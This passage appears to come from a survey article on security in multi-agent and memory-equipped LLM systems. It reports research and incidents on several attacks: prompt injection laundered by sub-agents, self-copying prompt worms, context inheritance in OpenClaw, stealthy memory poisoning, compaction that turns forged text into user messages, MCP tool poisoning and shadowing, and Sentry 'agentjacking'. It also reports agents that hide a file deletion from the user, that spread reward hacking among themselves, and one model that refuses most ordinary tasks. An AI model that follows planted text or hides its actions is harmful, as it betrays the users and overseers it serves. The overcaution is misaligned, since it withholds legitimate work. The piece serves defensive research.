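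The persuasion tactics and phrasing were nearly the same in both tests, but the perfect record in 3,000 runs did not carry over to a different way of stealing the same data. Naik and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the model wary of unfamiliar email addresses, but they didn't test this.

### How a paraphrase launders an instruction

Naik and colleagues also mixed their most and least resistant models. When GPT-4.1 mini was the orchestrator and Sonnet 4 powered the agents below it, the attack succeeded at most once in every 84 queries. When they swapped the models, it succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries, depending on the size of the database and the version of the attack.

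Sonnet 4 could recognise the planted text when it read it, but in the second arrangement, it was the orchestrator and never saw the original. The weaker database agent read the text and restated the instruction in its own words, without the features that made it look suspicious, so Sonnet 4 received what looked like a request from another agent on its team.

That explanation comes from reading the transcripts. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) measured a similar loss on newer models in two unmodified coding products. Anthropic's Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 for the sub-agents. OpenAI's Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol as the orchestrator and GPT-5.6 Terra for the sub-agents.

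The systems answered questions about 180 invented facts using a folder of files. The folder always contained a genuine record with the right answer, and the researchers added forged records that supported a wrong one. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. The table shows how many of the 180 answers the forgeries changed from right to wrong.

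| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note from a supposed expert | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, note from a supposed expert | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |

Delegating to an equally strong model added almost no errors, so the handover alone doesn't explain the failures. With the five forged documents, Opus 5 pointed out the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but the weaker sub-agent's summary mentioned the problem in only 96.

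The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 54 of 84 cases when the summary left out the warning and in 21 of 96 when the summary kept it, so lost information is only part of the problem. In the test with the expert's note, the orchestrator did only slightly worse without the warning, and the difference could be due to chance. Wang and Mannby didn't control what the sub-agents included, so summaries without the warning may have differed in other ways.

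The table shows forgeries that the strong models could catch, but they couldn't catch every forgery. Codex's orchestrator, reading the files alone, accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases, so a weak sub-agent could hardly have made things worse. Delegation is dangerous mainly when a weak sub-agent misses a forgery that a stronger model would have caught.

These forgeries changed answers but did not make the systems send data or run code. Wang and Mannby also tried planting an explicit instruction to automated readers, but the models resisted it everywhere they tested it. The forgeries that worked contained no instructions. Like the false error report, they succeeded by looking like ordinary information the system needed for its job.

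Whether an orchestrator accepts a false report depends on the channel as well as the wording. In a control test by Wang and Mannby, orchestrators accepted the same false report 85 per cent of the time when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's work, but 46 per cent of the time when it arrived as a message from another agent of equal rank.

Orchestrators can also give a sub-agent work outside its role. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious sub-agent could persuade a supervising agent to involve it in unrelated tasks. For example, a payments agent might try to get itself assigned to handle private messages. All six supervisor models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were vulnerable, and GPT-5.6 Sol complied in up to 93 per cent of the tasks.

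False evidence generally worked better than a bare claim. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a sub-agent that just announced a wider role succeeded in 16 per cent of tasks, while one that invented a history of doing such work succeeded in 99 per cent. The supervisor still completed 94 per cent of its tasks under the false-history attack, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

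The attacker in these tests controls the sub-agent itself, a much stronger position than the supplier's. Such control is realistic when an assistant calls on agents from other companies. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a planted document could make an honest sub-agent push for a bigger role in the same way.

Asking a second agent to check the work doesn't help if the same planted text takes over the checker too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a single case of this. A user wanted programming advice from a local page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator ran on MiniMax-M3 and its sub-agents on MiniMax-M2.5. The scenario called for one sub-agent to pursue the planted goal, but both the worker that fetched the page and the agent the orchestrator sent to verify the result did so. The verifier confirmed the page's title, headings and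 topics, but also carried out the deletion. The orchestrator then gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file.

### Text that copies itself

In the attacks described so far, planted text had to survive each agent's rewriting. Earlier researchers tried to avoid this by including an instruction for each agent to reproduce the text. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built such texts from four parts: an instruction to drop the original task, a job for each type of agent, a space for collecting stolen data, and an instruction to copy the whole text into the output.

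The tests used chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, injections that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent, while self-copying ones could go further. But self-copying injections are more complicated to follow. For data theft in teams that shared their whole message history, the simpler injections did better once there were more than three agents.

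GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But when it was compromised, it copied the text more accurately and carried out the attacker's tasks more reliably, so attacks on it succeeded more often overall. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One infected agent spread the text to everyone in about five turns in a town of ten, and in about eleven turns in a town of fifty. The infection died out unless the text also got the agents to rate it as important in their memories.

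*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) applied the idea to email assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve them when drafting replies. An assistant could retrieve an infected message and copy it into a reply, passing it to another person's assistant. The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one configuration, about one in five of the generated messages compromised a new assistant. The experiment ran in a closed test environment, so it is not evidence of a worm on public email systems.

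Later work has moved beyond copying a fixed text. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, tested in a contained network, that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each machine. Misbehaviour can also spread without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that when agents had seen a teammate's cheat on a programming test accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too.

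### Do safe agents make a safe system?

Researchers often say that a team of safe agents may not be safe. The evidence for this depends on what "safe" means.

The claim is clearly true if it means that each agent refuses openly harmful requests. GPT-4o refused them in Triedman and colleagues' tests, yet teams built on it still ran malicious code. But this is a low standard, because refusing a user's harmful request is a different skill from resisting planted text.

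Wang and Mannby's results suggest only that a team is limited by its weakest agent. Their systems failed when one agent was weak, but when every agent was strong, the team did about as well as the orchestrator alone. The results therefore don't show that a team of strong agents is unsafe.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the claim against a much stricter standard. They built teams from agents protected by CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans an agent's actions sees the user's request but never the text that tools return. Planted text can therefore affect the data an agent handles but can't add a step to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

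All three agents in a team had this protection and ran on GPT-5.2. A user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans as they did without the attack. But the orchestrator then inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted text and added an email to the attacker. Text that one agent handles as untrusted data thus becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering.

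They also proved that the problem is general. Their proof covers teams arranged as a tree, in which a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools. Suppose that one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text:

- If that agent has a child, some user request will lead it to call the tool and then send the child an instruction based on the result. The child's plan then depends on untrusted text.
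- If it has only a parent, the parent can ask it for the text and then call it again with an instruction based on the answer. Now its own plan depends on untrusted text.

So a team of two or more agents can lack control-flow integrity even if every agent in it has it. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough that each of these sequences results from some request, which is reasonable for general-purpose assistants. It shows that dangerous requests exist but does not establish how often users make them.

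Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection, for teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Every attack that still worked was a case of boundary laundering.

They also repeated the OMNI-LEAK attack on a protected team, and it failed in all five trials. That is a very small sample, but there is good reason to expect this result, because the database agent's planning model never sees the planted text. The text therefore can't make the model add a query to the private table.

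"Safe agents do not make a safe system" is therefore correct in the sense that securing each agent does not guarantee a secure system, but doing so stopped nearly all the attacks in these tests. The remaining weakness is in how agents pass text to each other, and a developer has to deal with it there.

### What the laboratory set-ups leave out

Low success rates in the same tests are hard to interpret. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Newer models seem to resist these particular attacks far better. But Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the test environment with hostile use, and an attack can't hijack a task that the model refuses to start. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite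 had a rate of only 2.1 per cent, but it also completed just 28 per cent of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks.

Neither explanation applies to GPT-5.5, which completed 87 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues still warn against treating its score of zero as immunity, because the test uses a fixed set of attacks and a determined attacker would adapt.

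Most of these experiments also assume that the attacker has already planted the text. Naik and colleagues deliberately leave out how it gets into the database. An attacker might be a junior employee with permission to add records, or a customer whose complaint the firm files automatically. All five of the study's test questions concern departments, the field that holds the planted text. In a real firm, many queries would never touch that record, so the study's figures better describe queries that read the text than queries overall.

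Wang and Mannby forced their orchestrators to delegate, although both products can also read files themselves. The attack failed when they tried it in a code repository, where a quick search is enough to check a claim.

The agent teams also lacked protections a careful company might add. Triedman and colleagues chose frameworks that need little configuration, which excluded many business systems. Naik and colleagues had no monitor on messages between agents, and recommend adding one. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's optional rules about who may receive which data, because any choice of rules would have affected the results.

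Other simplifications make the attacks look less effective than they might be. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as failed if private data went to the wrong address, even though the firm would still have lost control of the data. Most of the tests also end when the task does, but a real compromise can spread to new sub-agents and later sessions.

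## How does a compromise pass to new sub-agents and later sessions?

The office assistant has a fixed set of four agents, but in many systems the orchestrator creates sub-agents as it works, and those may create others. Each new agent needs information, and the easiest way for a framework to provide it is to copy the creating agent's entire context. If hidden instructions from the supplier's invoice are in the orchestrator's context, the sub-agent receives them too.

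Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examine what happens at that moment in *When Child Inherits*. They assume an attacker has already compromised one agent, for instance by prompt injection, and work out how far the damage can spread.

### What a child agent should receive

In this model, the agents form a tree with a main agent at the root, and every other agent is the child of the agent that created it. Each child has a role, such as retrieval or monitoring, that determines which tools and services it may use. Its memory mode determines whether it starts with all of its parent's memory, a selection of it, or none. "Memory" here means everything an agent can draw on, including the live conversation.

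A secure system keeps three rules, which Cai and colleagues call invariants:

1. Memory isolation: a child holds no more of its parent's memory than its mode allows. If m(a) is the parent's memory and m(b) the child's, then m(b) must lie within m(a) in full mode and within the parent's chosen selection in partial mode. In the third mode, the child inherits nothing.
2. Resource access: a child can use only the tools and services that its role permits.
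3. Termination scope: by default, only an agent's parent or the main agent can stop it.

The model also has two kinds of child. A session-based child keeps up a conversation over many turns, sometimes directly with the user. A task-oriented child does one job from a prepared prompt and returns the result.

### Four weaknesses

Cai and colleagues looked for violations in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and found four weaknesses.

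OpenClaw gave each session-based child its parent's complete working state, including the chat history, whatever the child's job was. Any text planted in the parent's memory was therefore copied to the child and then to the child's own session-based children, so a single injection into the main agent reached every session-based descendant. Lee and Tiwari's self-copying texts worked only if each agent reproduced them, whereas OpenClaw did the copying itself.

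A narrow task prompt can keep a compromise from passing to a new sub-agent. If the orchestrator asks the new agent only whether a certain order matches a certain amount, that agent doesn't see the rest of the invoice. The protection is partial because the orchestrator writes the prompt after reading the planted text and may restate the attacker's instruction in it, as the weaker agents did in the OMNI-LEAK tests.

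Sub-agents also received tools that their roles did not require. By default, OpenClaw withheld only four tools, which manage sessions. A sub-agent created to tell jokes could still browse the web, change files and, where the owner had enabled it, run commands on the computer. It could use these tools to carry out an inherited instruction.

A sub-agent that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's context doesn't receive later changes to that context. If someone notices the invoice's hidden text and removes it from the orchestrator's context after the sub-agent is created, the text remains in the sub-agent's copy. The sub-agent also misses legitimate corrections, such as a user withdrawing an earlier request.

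Finally, one sub-agent could stop another with the same parent. An attacker who controls one of them could use this to shut down an agent that monitors or checks the others' work.

### What the researchers demonstrated

The researchers tested OpenClaw version 3.13 with mostly default settings, but they enabled command-line access. To test inheritance, they told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then created a sub-agent to tell jokes about history and never mentioned the file to it. When they sent it a message containing "popcorn", the sub-agent read out the file, including text they had since added.

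In the tool test, another sub-agent ran a malicious program disguised as an audio file and set it to start whenever the user logged in. In the termination test, a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin every half hour followed an instruction to stop a second sub-agent that was tracking the price continuously.

The test of stale information was less direct. The main agent read a shared file marked safe and recorded that it had passed the check, while a sub-agent changed the file to mark it as compromised. The main agent's record did not change. This is a real fault, but a familiar one wherever two processes share a file. The test doesn't show a sub-agent acting on planted text after that text has been removed from the main agent. That more worrying case follows from the design, since nothing updates the sub-agent's copy, but the researchers didn't test it.

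In all these tests the researchers gave the instructions themselves, and they report no success rates. The tests show that the framework had no barrier against these instructions, but not that an outsider would achieve the same result with one poisoned email.

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five more vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI). They saw the core behaviours with all five and take this as evidence that the fault is in the framework. This is convincing for inheritance, because ordinary code does the copying whichever model is in use. It is less convincing for running a disguised program or stopping a sibling, because a more cautious model could refuse.

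Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, create only task-oriented sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts from a prompt written for its role, so planted text spreads to it only if the parent includes it, and the attack on a sibling doesn't apply. Both frameworks still have problems with stale information, and neither strictly limits tools by role, though Hermes asks the user to confirm some dangerous commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to missing features rather than to a deliberate decision to isolate sub-agents' contexts, and warn that new features could bring the weaknesses back.

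### Repairs, and the problem of labelling memory

Cai and colleagues propose three repairs:

- A capability registry records each child's permitted tools when its parent creates it, and ordinary code checks every call against the list. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and a parent can't grant anything it doesn't hold. The power to stop an agent applies only to one's own children.
- Role-limited memory replaces full copying. The system divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and gives the child only those that its role is cleared to see.
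- A revocation log lists every segment that the parent has withdrawn or changed. A child checks the log before acting on anything it inherited.

The registry is the most straightforward defense because it works even when the model follows planted text. It can't help when an agent's role requires a dangerous tool. A mail-sending agent, for example, must be able to send mail, and the registry has no information about who prompted a particular message.

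The log is useful only once someone has found the planted text. If the response to a withdrawn segment is left to the child's model, the result is as uncertain as any other model decision, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework blocks actions based on outdated material.

Role-limited memory depends on correct labels, and Cai and colleagues leave the accuracy of labelling to future work. Accurate labelling is hard because a language model that assigns the labels has to read the attacker's text, and may accept a description that the attacker supplies.

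The labels in the paper's example are also a problem because they rank memory only by sensitivity, from public through task-specific to privileged. A child agent receives everything up to its clearance, which keeps secrets away from agents that don't need them. But a hidden instruction on a web page comes from a public source, so it could get the lowest label and go to every child. To stop it, the labels would also have to record where the text came from and how far to trust it.

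### How a false memory outlasts its source

Planted text may last in a sub-agent only until its job ends, but it can stay in a memory store for months. Microsoft (2026) describes memory poisoning as an outsider putting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, so that the assistant treats them as the user's legitimate preferences. Greshake and colleagues showed a simple version on their mock assistant in 2023.

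Records get into memory in two main ways. The model may write a note itself with a file tool, as OpenClaw's does, or separate software may process each finished session and save a summary, a list of facts or the full text. An insider with excessive cloud permissions may also be able to alter the stored records directly.

The system loads some saved files at the start of every session. It keeps other records in a database and retrieves those most similar to the user's new request, usually by converting the records and the request into lists of numbers and comparing them. An attacker who wants a record retrieved when the clerk pays a bill can therefore word it like a request about paying bills.

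By then, the original email is no longer in the context, and the record may look like something the user once said. Deleting the email makes no difference because the assistant no longer reads it.

Early experiments on poisoning an agent's memory gave the attacker a strong position. AgentPoison, from 2024, assumed the attacker had direct access to the memory store. MINJA, from 2025, needed only ordinary conversation with the agent, but the attacker still had to be one of its users. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that MINJA had a success rate of over 95 per cent for planting records and over 70 per cent for the whole attack. It also mentions a January 2026 finding that the test conditions were idealised.

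*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack on office assistants by someone without direct access to them. The attacker sends the assistant's user an email or calendar invitation. In one scenario, the attacker emails a false new address for a colleague. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

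One study tested five memory systems with four models in 16 scenarios, after filling each memory with a simulated week of work. The systems stored the attacker's planted text about 98 per cent of the time, and it changed the assistant's later behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent figure applies to requests the attacker had anticipated, because each scenario used one request that matched the planted text.

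ExpeL, a system that stores examples of past work, was the least affected, with rates between 28 and 63 per cent depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because it treats a memory as an example rather than an established fact. But ExpeL was by far the most vulnerable to a standard prompt injection, which worked 92 per cent of the time.

The same study tried screening records with a language model when saving and retrieving them. The strictest combination cut the attack's average success to below 12 per cent for three of the models and to 20 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the screening and didn't try to get round it.

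### Planting a memory without the user noticing

A user who sees the assistant save a false address can correct it, so *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) uses a stricter test. The attacker sends one email, never sees the agent's reaction and can't try again. The attack counts as a full success only if the agent stores the false memory, doesn't reveal this in its reply, and acts on the memory in a later session.

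The researchers trained a small language model, MemGhost, against an imitation agent to write such emails. They then sent the emails through a real mail server to agents they hadn't used in training. The table gives results for 56 false memories on two of these agents, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and one built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit with Sonnet 4.6.

| How the agent came to read the email | GPT-5.4: stored | GPT-5.4: full success | Sonnet 4.6: stored | Sonnet 4.6: full success |
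|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled check, with no user present | 96% | 88% | 73% | 71% |
| User asks about the inbox | 95% | 75% | 52% | 48% |
| User also asks what the agent checked and did | 68% | 2% | 34% | 23% |

Hand-written emails that asked the agent to quietly save something never worked on either model. The high success rates therefore depended on a trained attacker, although the training used a model with only four billion parameters.

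The scheduled checks are the clearest example of how hidden work helps an attacker, because nobody is waiting for a reply and the system may show the user nothing unless it finds something urgent. Asking the agent to account for its actions exposed nearly every attack on GPT-5.4, but the agent still stored the false memory in two cases out of three. The user would have to read the account and then remove the false memory.

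When a user asked about the inbox, MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98 per cent of cases, but the attack fully succeeded in only 21 per cent. The model's working notes appeared in its replies, which accidentally gave users some protection. Zhang and colleagues warn that these attacks may be harder to notice in agents that keep such notes out of their replies.

The figures are high partly because the researchers tested only false memories that had already been shown to work once stored. They started with 200, inserted each directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. They also assumed that the email had passed any spam filter, and they began each run with a clean workspace, whereas a real assistant may have months of records.

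*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports the same kind of delayed attack on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, in which planted content could make them save fabricated memories. Warnings in the prompt gave inconsistent protection.

### What happens over many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through sequences of up to 60 sessions. They added the text once, usually to a tool result in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary work. Every later session began with a fresh context, so the text could return only through memory.

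In the main tests, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with five memory systems. They used a plain version of the planted text and a version tuned to each system. They also ran tests in which the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Later tasks affected, memory already filled | Runs affected at least once, memory already filled |
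|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 5% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 2% | 13% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 3% | 22% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5% | 45% |

The attack succeeds less often when the memory is full, because the planted record is only one of many that could be retrieved. Part of the drop arises because the runs with a filled memory also mixed banking, travel and office tasks, and text aimed at one kind of task works less well on another. With Memora, the attacker affected only one later task in twenty but succeeded at least once in nearly half the runs (last column), which is still worrying because one success is enough if the goal is a single payment.

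The differences come mostly from retrieval. Graphiti stored the plain text in 98 per cent of runs but brought it back in only a third of later sessions, because its search returns short facts about how things are related and often leaves out the passage they came from. Letta loads a block of core memory every time. When planted text got into that block, its effect hardly faded over more than 30 sessions, but it seldom got in when ordinary history had filled the memory first.

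Yang and colleagues also traced which records the planted text was retrieved from. An agent that follows a poisoned record performs the attacker's action, and the system then saves that session as a new memory. With the tuned text, 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned record retrieved at least one of these later ones, depending on the system. Deleting the first record would have left the later ones in place. A firm that discovers a poisoned email may therefore have to trace everything the assistant has written since, as well as any sub-agent still working from an old copy.

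Systems with better memory seem to be more exposed to attack. In the tests with a filled memory, A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions about old conversations correctly (77 and 75 per cent), and the attack also affected them most often. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also concludes that saving and retrieving records freely improves performance on long tasks and gives attackers more opportunities.

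### Summaries of long contexts

When an agent's context is nearly full, a summariser condenses it and the system discards the original, which developers call compaction. The agent can then lose track of where text came from, even within a single session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the products that use compaction, and observes that an agent can reread its files but has no other copy of a rule that existed only in the context.

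An attacker can exploit this by planting text that makes the summary omit a safety rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven models this way. GLM-5.1 never broke the rules after an ordinary summary, but did so in 22 per cent of cases after the researchers planted a fixed passage. The fixed passage did not work on a Claude model, but when the researchers searched for more effective wording, the model broke the rules in 65 per cent of cases on a small set of tasks.

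A summary can also make a stranger's text appear to come from the user. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that Codex prompts the model to include user preferences, next steps and critical data in the summary. The next model then receives a note to "build on the work that has already been done". In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the product inserted the summary as a user message.

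Compaction can undermine defences that take their permissions from the user's request. Progent, a research system, reads the latest user message, lists the actions the request calls for and blocks everything else. In one example, a user asked a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent read a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the payment because the user had only asked a question. When the conversation was then compacted into a summary, the summary listed the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent read the summary as the user's request and permitted exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

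Progent's own integrations set permissions once per session, which would have avoided this weakness. Fei and colleagues modified Progent to set them for each request, because the agent completed only 12 per cent of later tasks with fixed permissions, compared with 68 per cent after the change. The weakness they found is therefore in a modified version, but a developer would have good reason to make the same change.

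Better summaries don't solve the problem. Leading models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted data. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent, and a forged notice gave a different one. When one model wrote permissions based on the summary, they allowed payment to the forged account in 91 per cent of cases. With another model, they did so in 59 per cent. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

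Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any defence that sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where the right-hand side, the total variation distance, measures how different the text is in the two cases, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for no overlap. If the forgery looks exactly like a real notice, the distance is 0 and the defence accepts both equally often. A planted instruction is easier to catch because legitimate records seldom contain anything like it.

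Their repair gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. Ordinary code attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and preserves the message word for word through compaction. The agent still works from the summary, but the permission system receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order, and blocks every action if any message is missing or altered. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs, and the design also withstood eight attacks built to defeat it.

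It can't protect a detail that the user leaves to a document. If the clerk asks the office assistant to pay an invoice and the account number appears only in the invoice, the clerk's request is authentic but can't be used to check the number. The system would have to verify the invoice's source.

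## How do tools and add-ons steer the agents that use them?

Before the clerk types anything, the office assistant's orchestrator already has in its context descriptions of the agents and tools it can call. The model cannot inspect their code, so it relies on these descriptions to decide what to call and how. An outside company that supplies a tool usually writes the description too.

### How a tool reaches the model

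A tool definition consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters (the inputs the tool accepts). According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's software inserts these definitions into the system message, where the developer's instructions normally go. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement, in which the software combines the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into one system prompt. Tool results enter the context after each call.

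An attacker can therefore use either a tool's definition or its results, and the definition is in the context even if the model never calls the tool. Models learn to rank the developer's instructions above tool results, and a tool's description has a privileged position because it arrives alongside those instructions, even if a stranger wrote it. Developers also want the model to follow the description. Anthropic recommends at least three or four sentences on what a tool does and when to use it, so a legitimate description is already a set of instructions.

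The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to add tools written by other people. An application connects to an MCP server (a program that offers tools), requests a list of its tools, and gives their definitions to the model. Users often connect several servers at once. The MCP specification allows a server to change its list of tools.

When a tool leads an agent astray, the cause may be any of these:

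1. The tool's description was hostile from the start.
2. The description was harmless when the user approved it, and someone changed it later.
3. The tool is honest but returned hostile content that a stranger wrote.
4. The agent loaded a hostile instruction file, such as a skill.

### One server's description, another server's tool

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the first case in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description. The researchers tested the attack on Cursor, a popular coding assistant.

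Their first malicious tool was presented as a way to add two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private login key, pass their contents to the tool through a spare parameter, and keep the user occupied with an explanation of the mathematics. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the key, even when expanded.

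In the second test, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one provided the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it called the trusted email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. The attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, did not need Cursor to call the adding tool.

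The user's earlier approval of the two servers did not help because it did not cover the effect of one tool's description on another tool. It allowed the agent to send email, which it did, and to add numbers, which it never had to do. The user had no chance to approve that effect and probably never saw the full description, since many applications show a shortened version. The false recipient appeared only in the arguments of the email call, so a user would have had to check those to notice it.

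Similarly, the protocol's maintainers describe risk on their blog as a property of the whole session rather than of any single server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do. Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only, but a hostile server can lie, so under the specification, applications should trust these labels only if they trust the server.

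### How often poisoned descriptions work

Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning but gave no success rates. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured it using 353 genuine tools from 45 public MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to the model's system prompt, made an ordinary request and recorded which tool the model called. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used one of the genuine tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description.

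Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, with a high of 72.8 per cent against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered a detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, worked best, at 46.7 per cent. Rules that told the model to perform an extra action before a related task worked 26.7 per cent of the time. The difference is unsurprising, because a model that changes the recipient is still doing roughly what the user asked.

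Every model refused less than 3 per cent of the time. When attacks failed, the model had usually ignored the description. In 18.9 per cent of failures, however, it called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success because a user would be more likely to notice it. The success rate therefore understates how often the description influenced the model.

The researchers also took attack texts that an older test had planted in tool results and put them in tool descriptions, and the success rate fell to almost zero. The researchers suggest this is because a tool result is the newest text in the context and attracts attention, while a description is one of many and has to specify when it applies. A low success rate through one route is therefore weak evidence about the other.

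*MCPTox* also concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable. There is good evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability, since turning it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 points in all four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, because the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current products.

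### A trusted add-on that changes later

Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, an attack the company calls a "rug pull". Some applications ask for approval only at installation. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for testing MCP security, points out that such changes stay hidden because nothing monitors the descriptions in real time.

An attacker can also change an add-on without being its publisher, as happened in July 2025 to Amazon Q Developer, an AWS coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the incident to an access token with too many permissions in the extension's build system. An outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically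 included that code in version 1.84.0.

The added code was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line assistant when a user opened the extension, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a vulnerability record. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes the aim as deleting users' files and cloud resources. So the attacker used an ordinary software compromise to deliver instructions to an AI agent, which would have done the damage with the user's access.

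The code contained a syntax error and failed to run. AWS found that it had not changed any services or customer environments. The company withdrew the version and told users to install 1.85.0. The incident shows that hostile instructions can reach customers through an official release, but not how the assistant would have responded to them.

### An honest tool that returns hostile text

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, described an attack it calls "agentjacking". Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) concerns Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. The attack leaves Sentry's tool and its description unchanged:

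1. The attacker copies a website's Sentry key from the page's code. Sentry makes this key public by design, so that visitors' browsers can report errors. It allows anyone to submit a report but not to read one.
2. The attacker submits a false error report with a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. The advice contains a command.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors.
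4. The agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's permissions.

This attack resembles the false error report that Triedman and colleagues used to hijack teams of agents, except that the attacker needs only a public form of access to a service the developer already trusts. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85 per cent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the command even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

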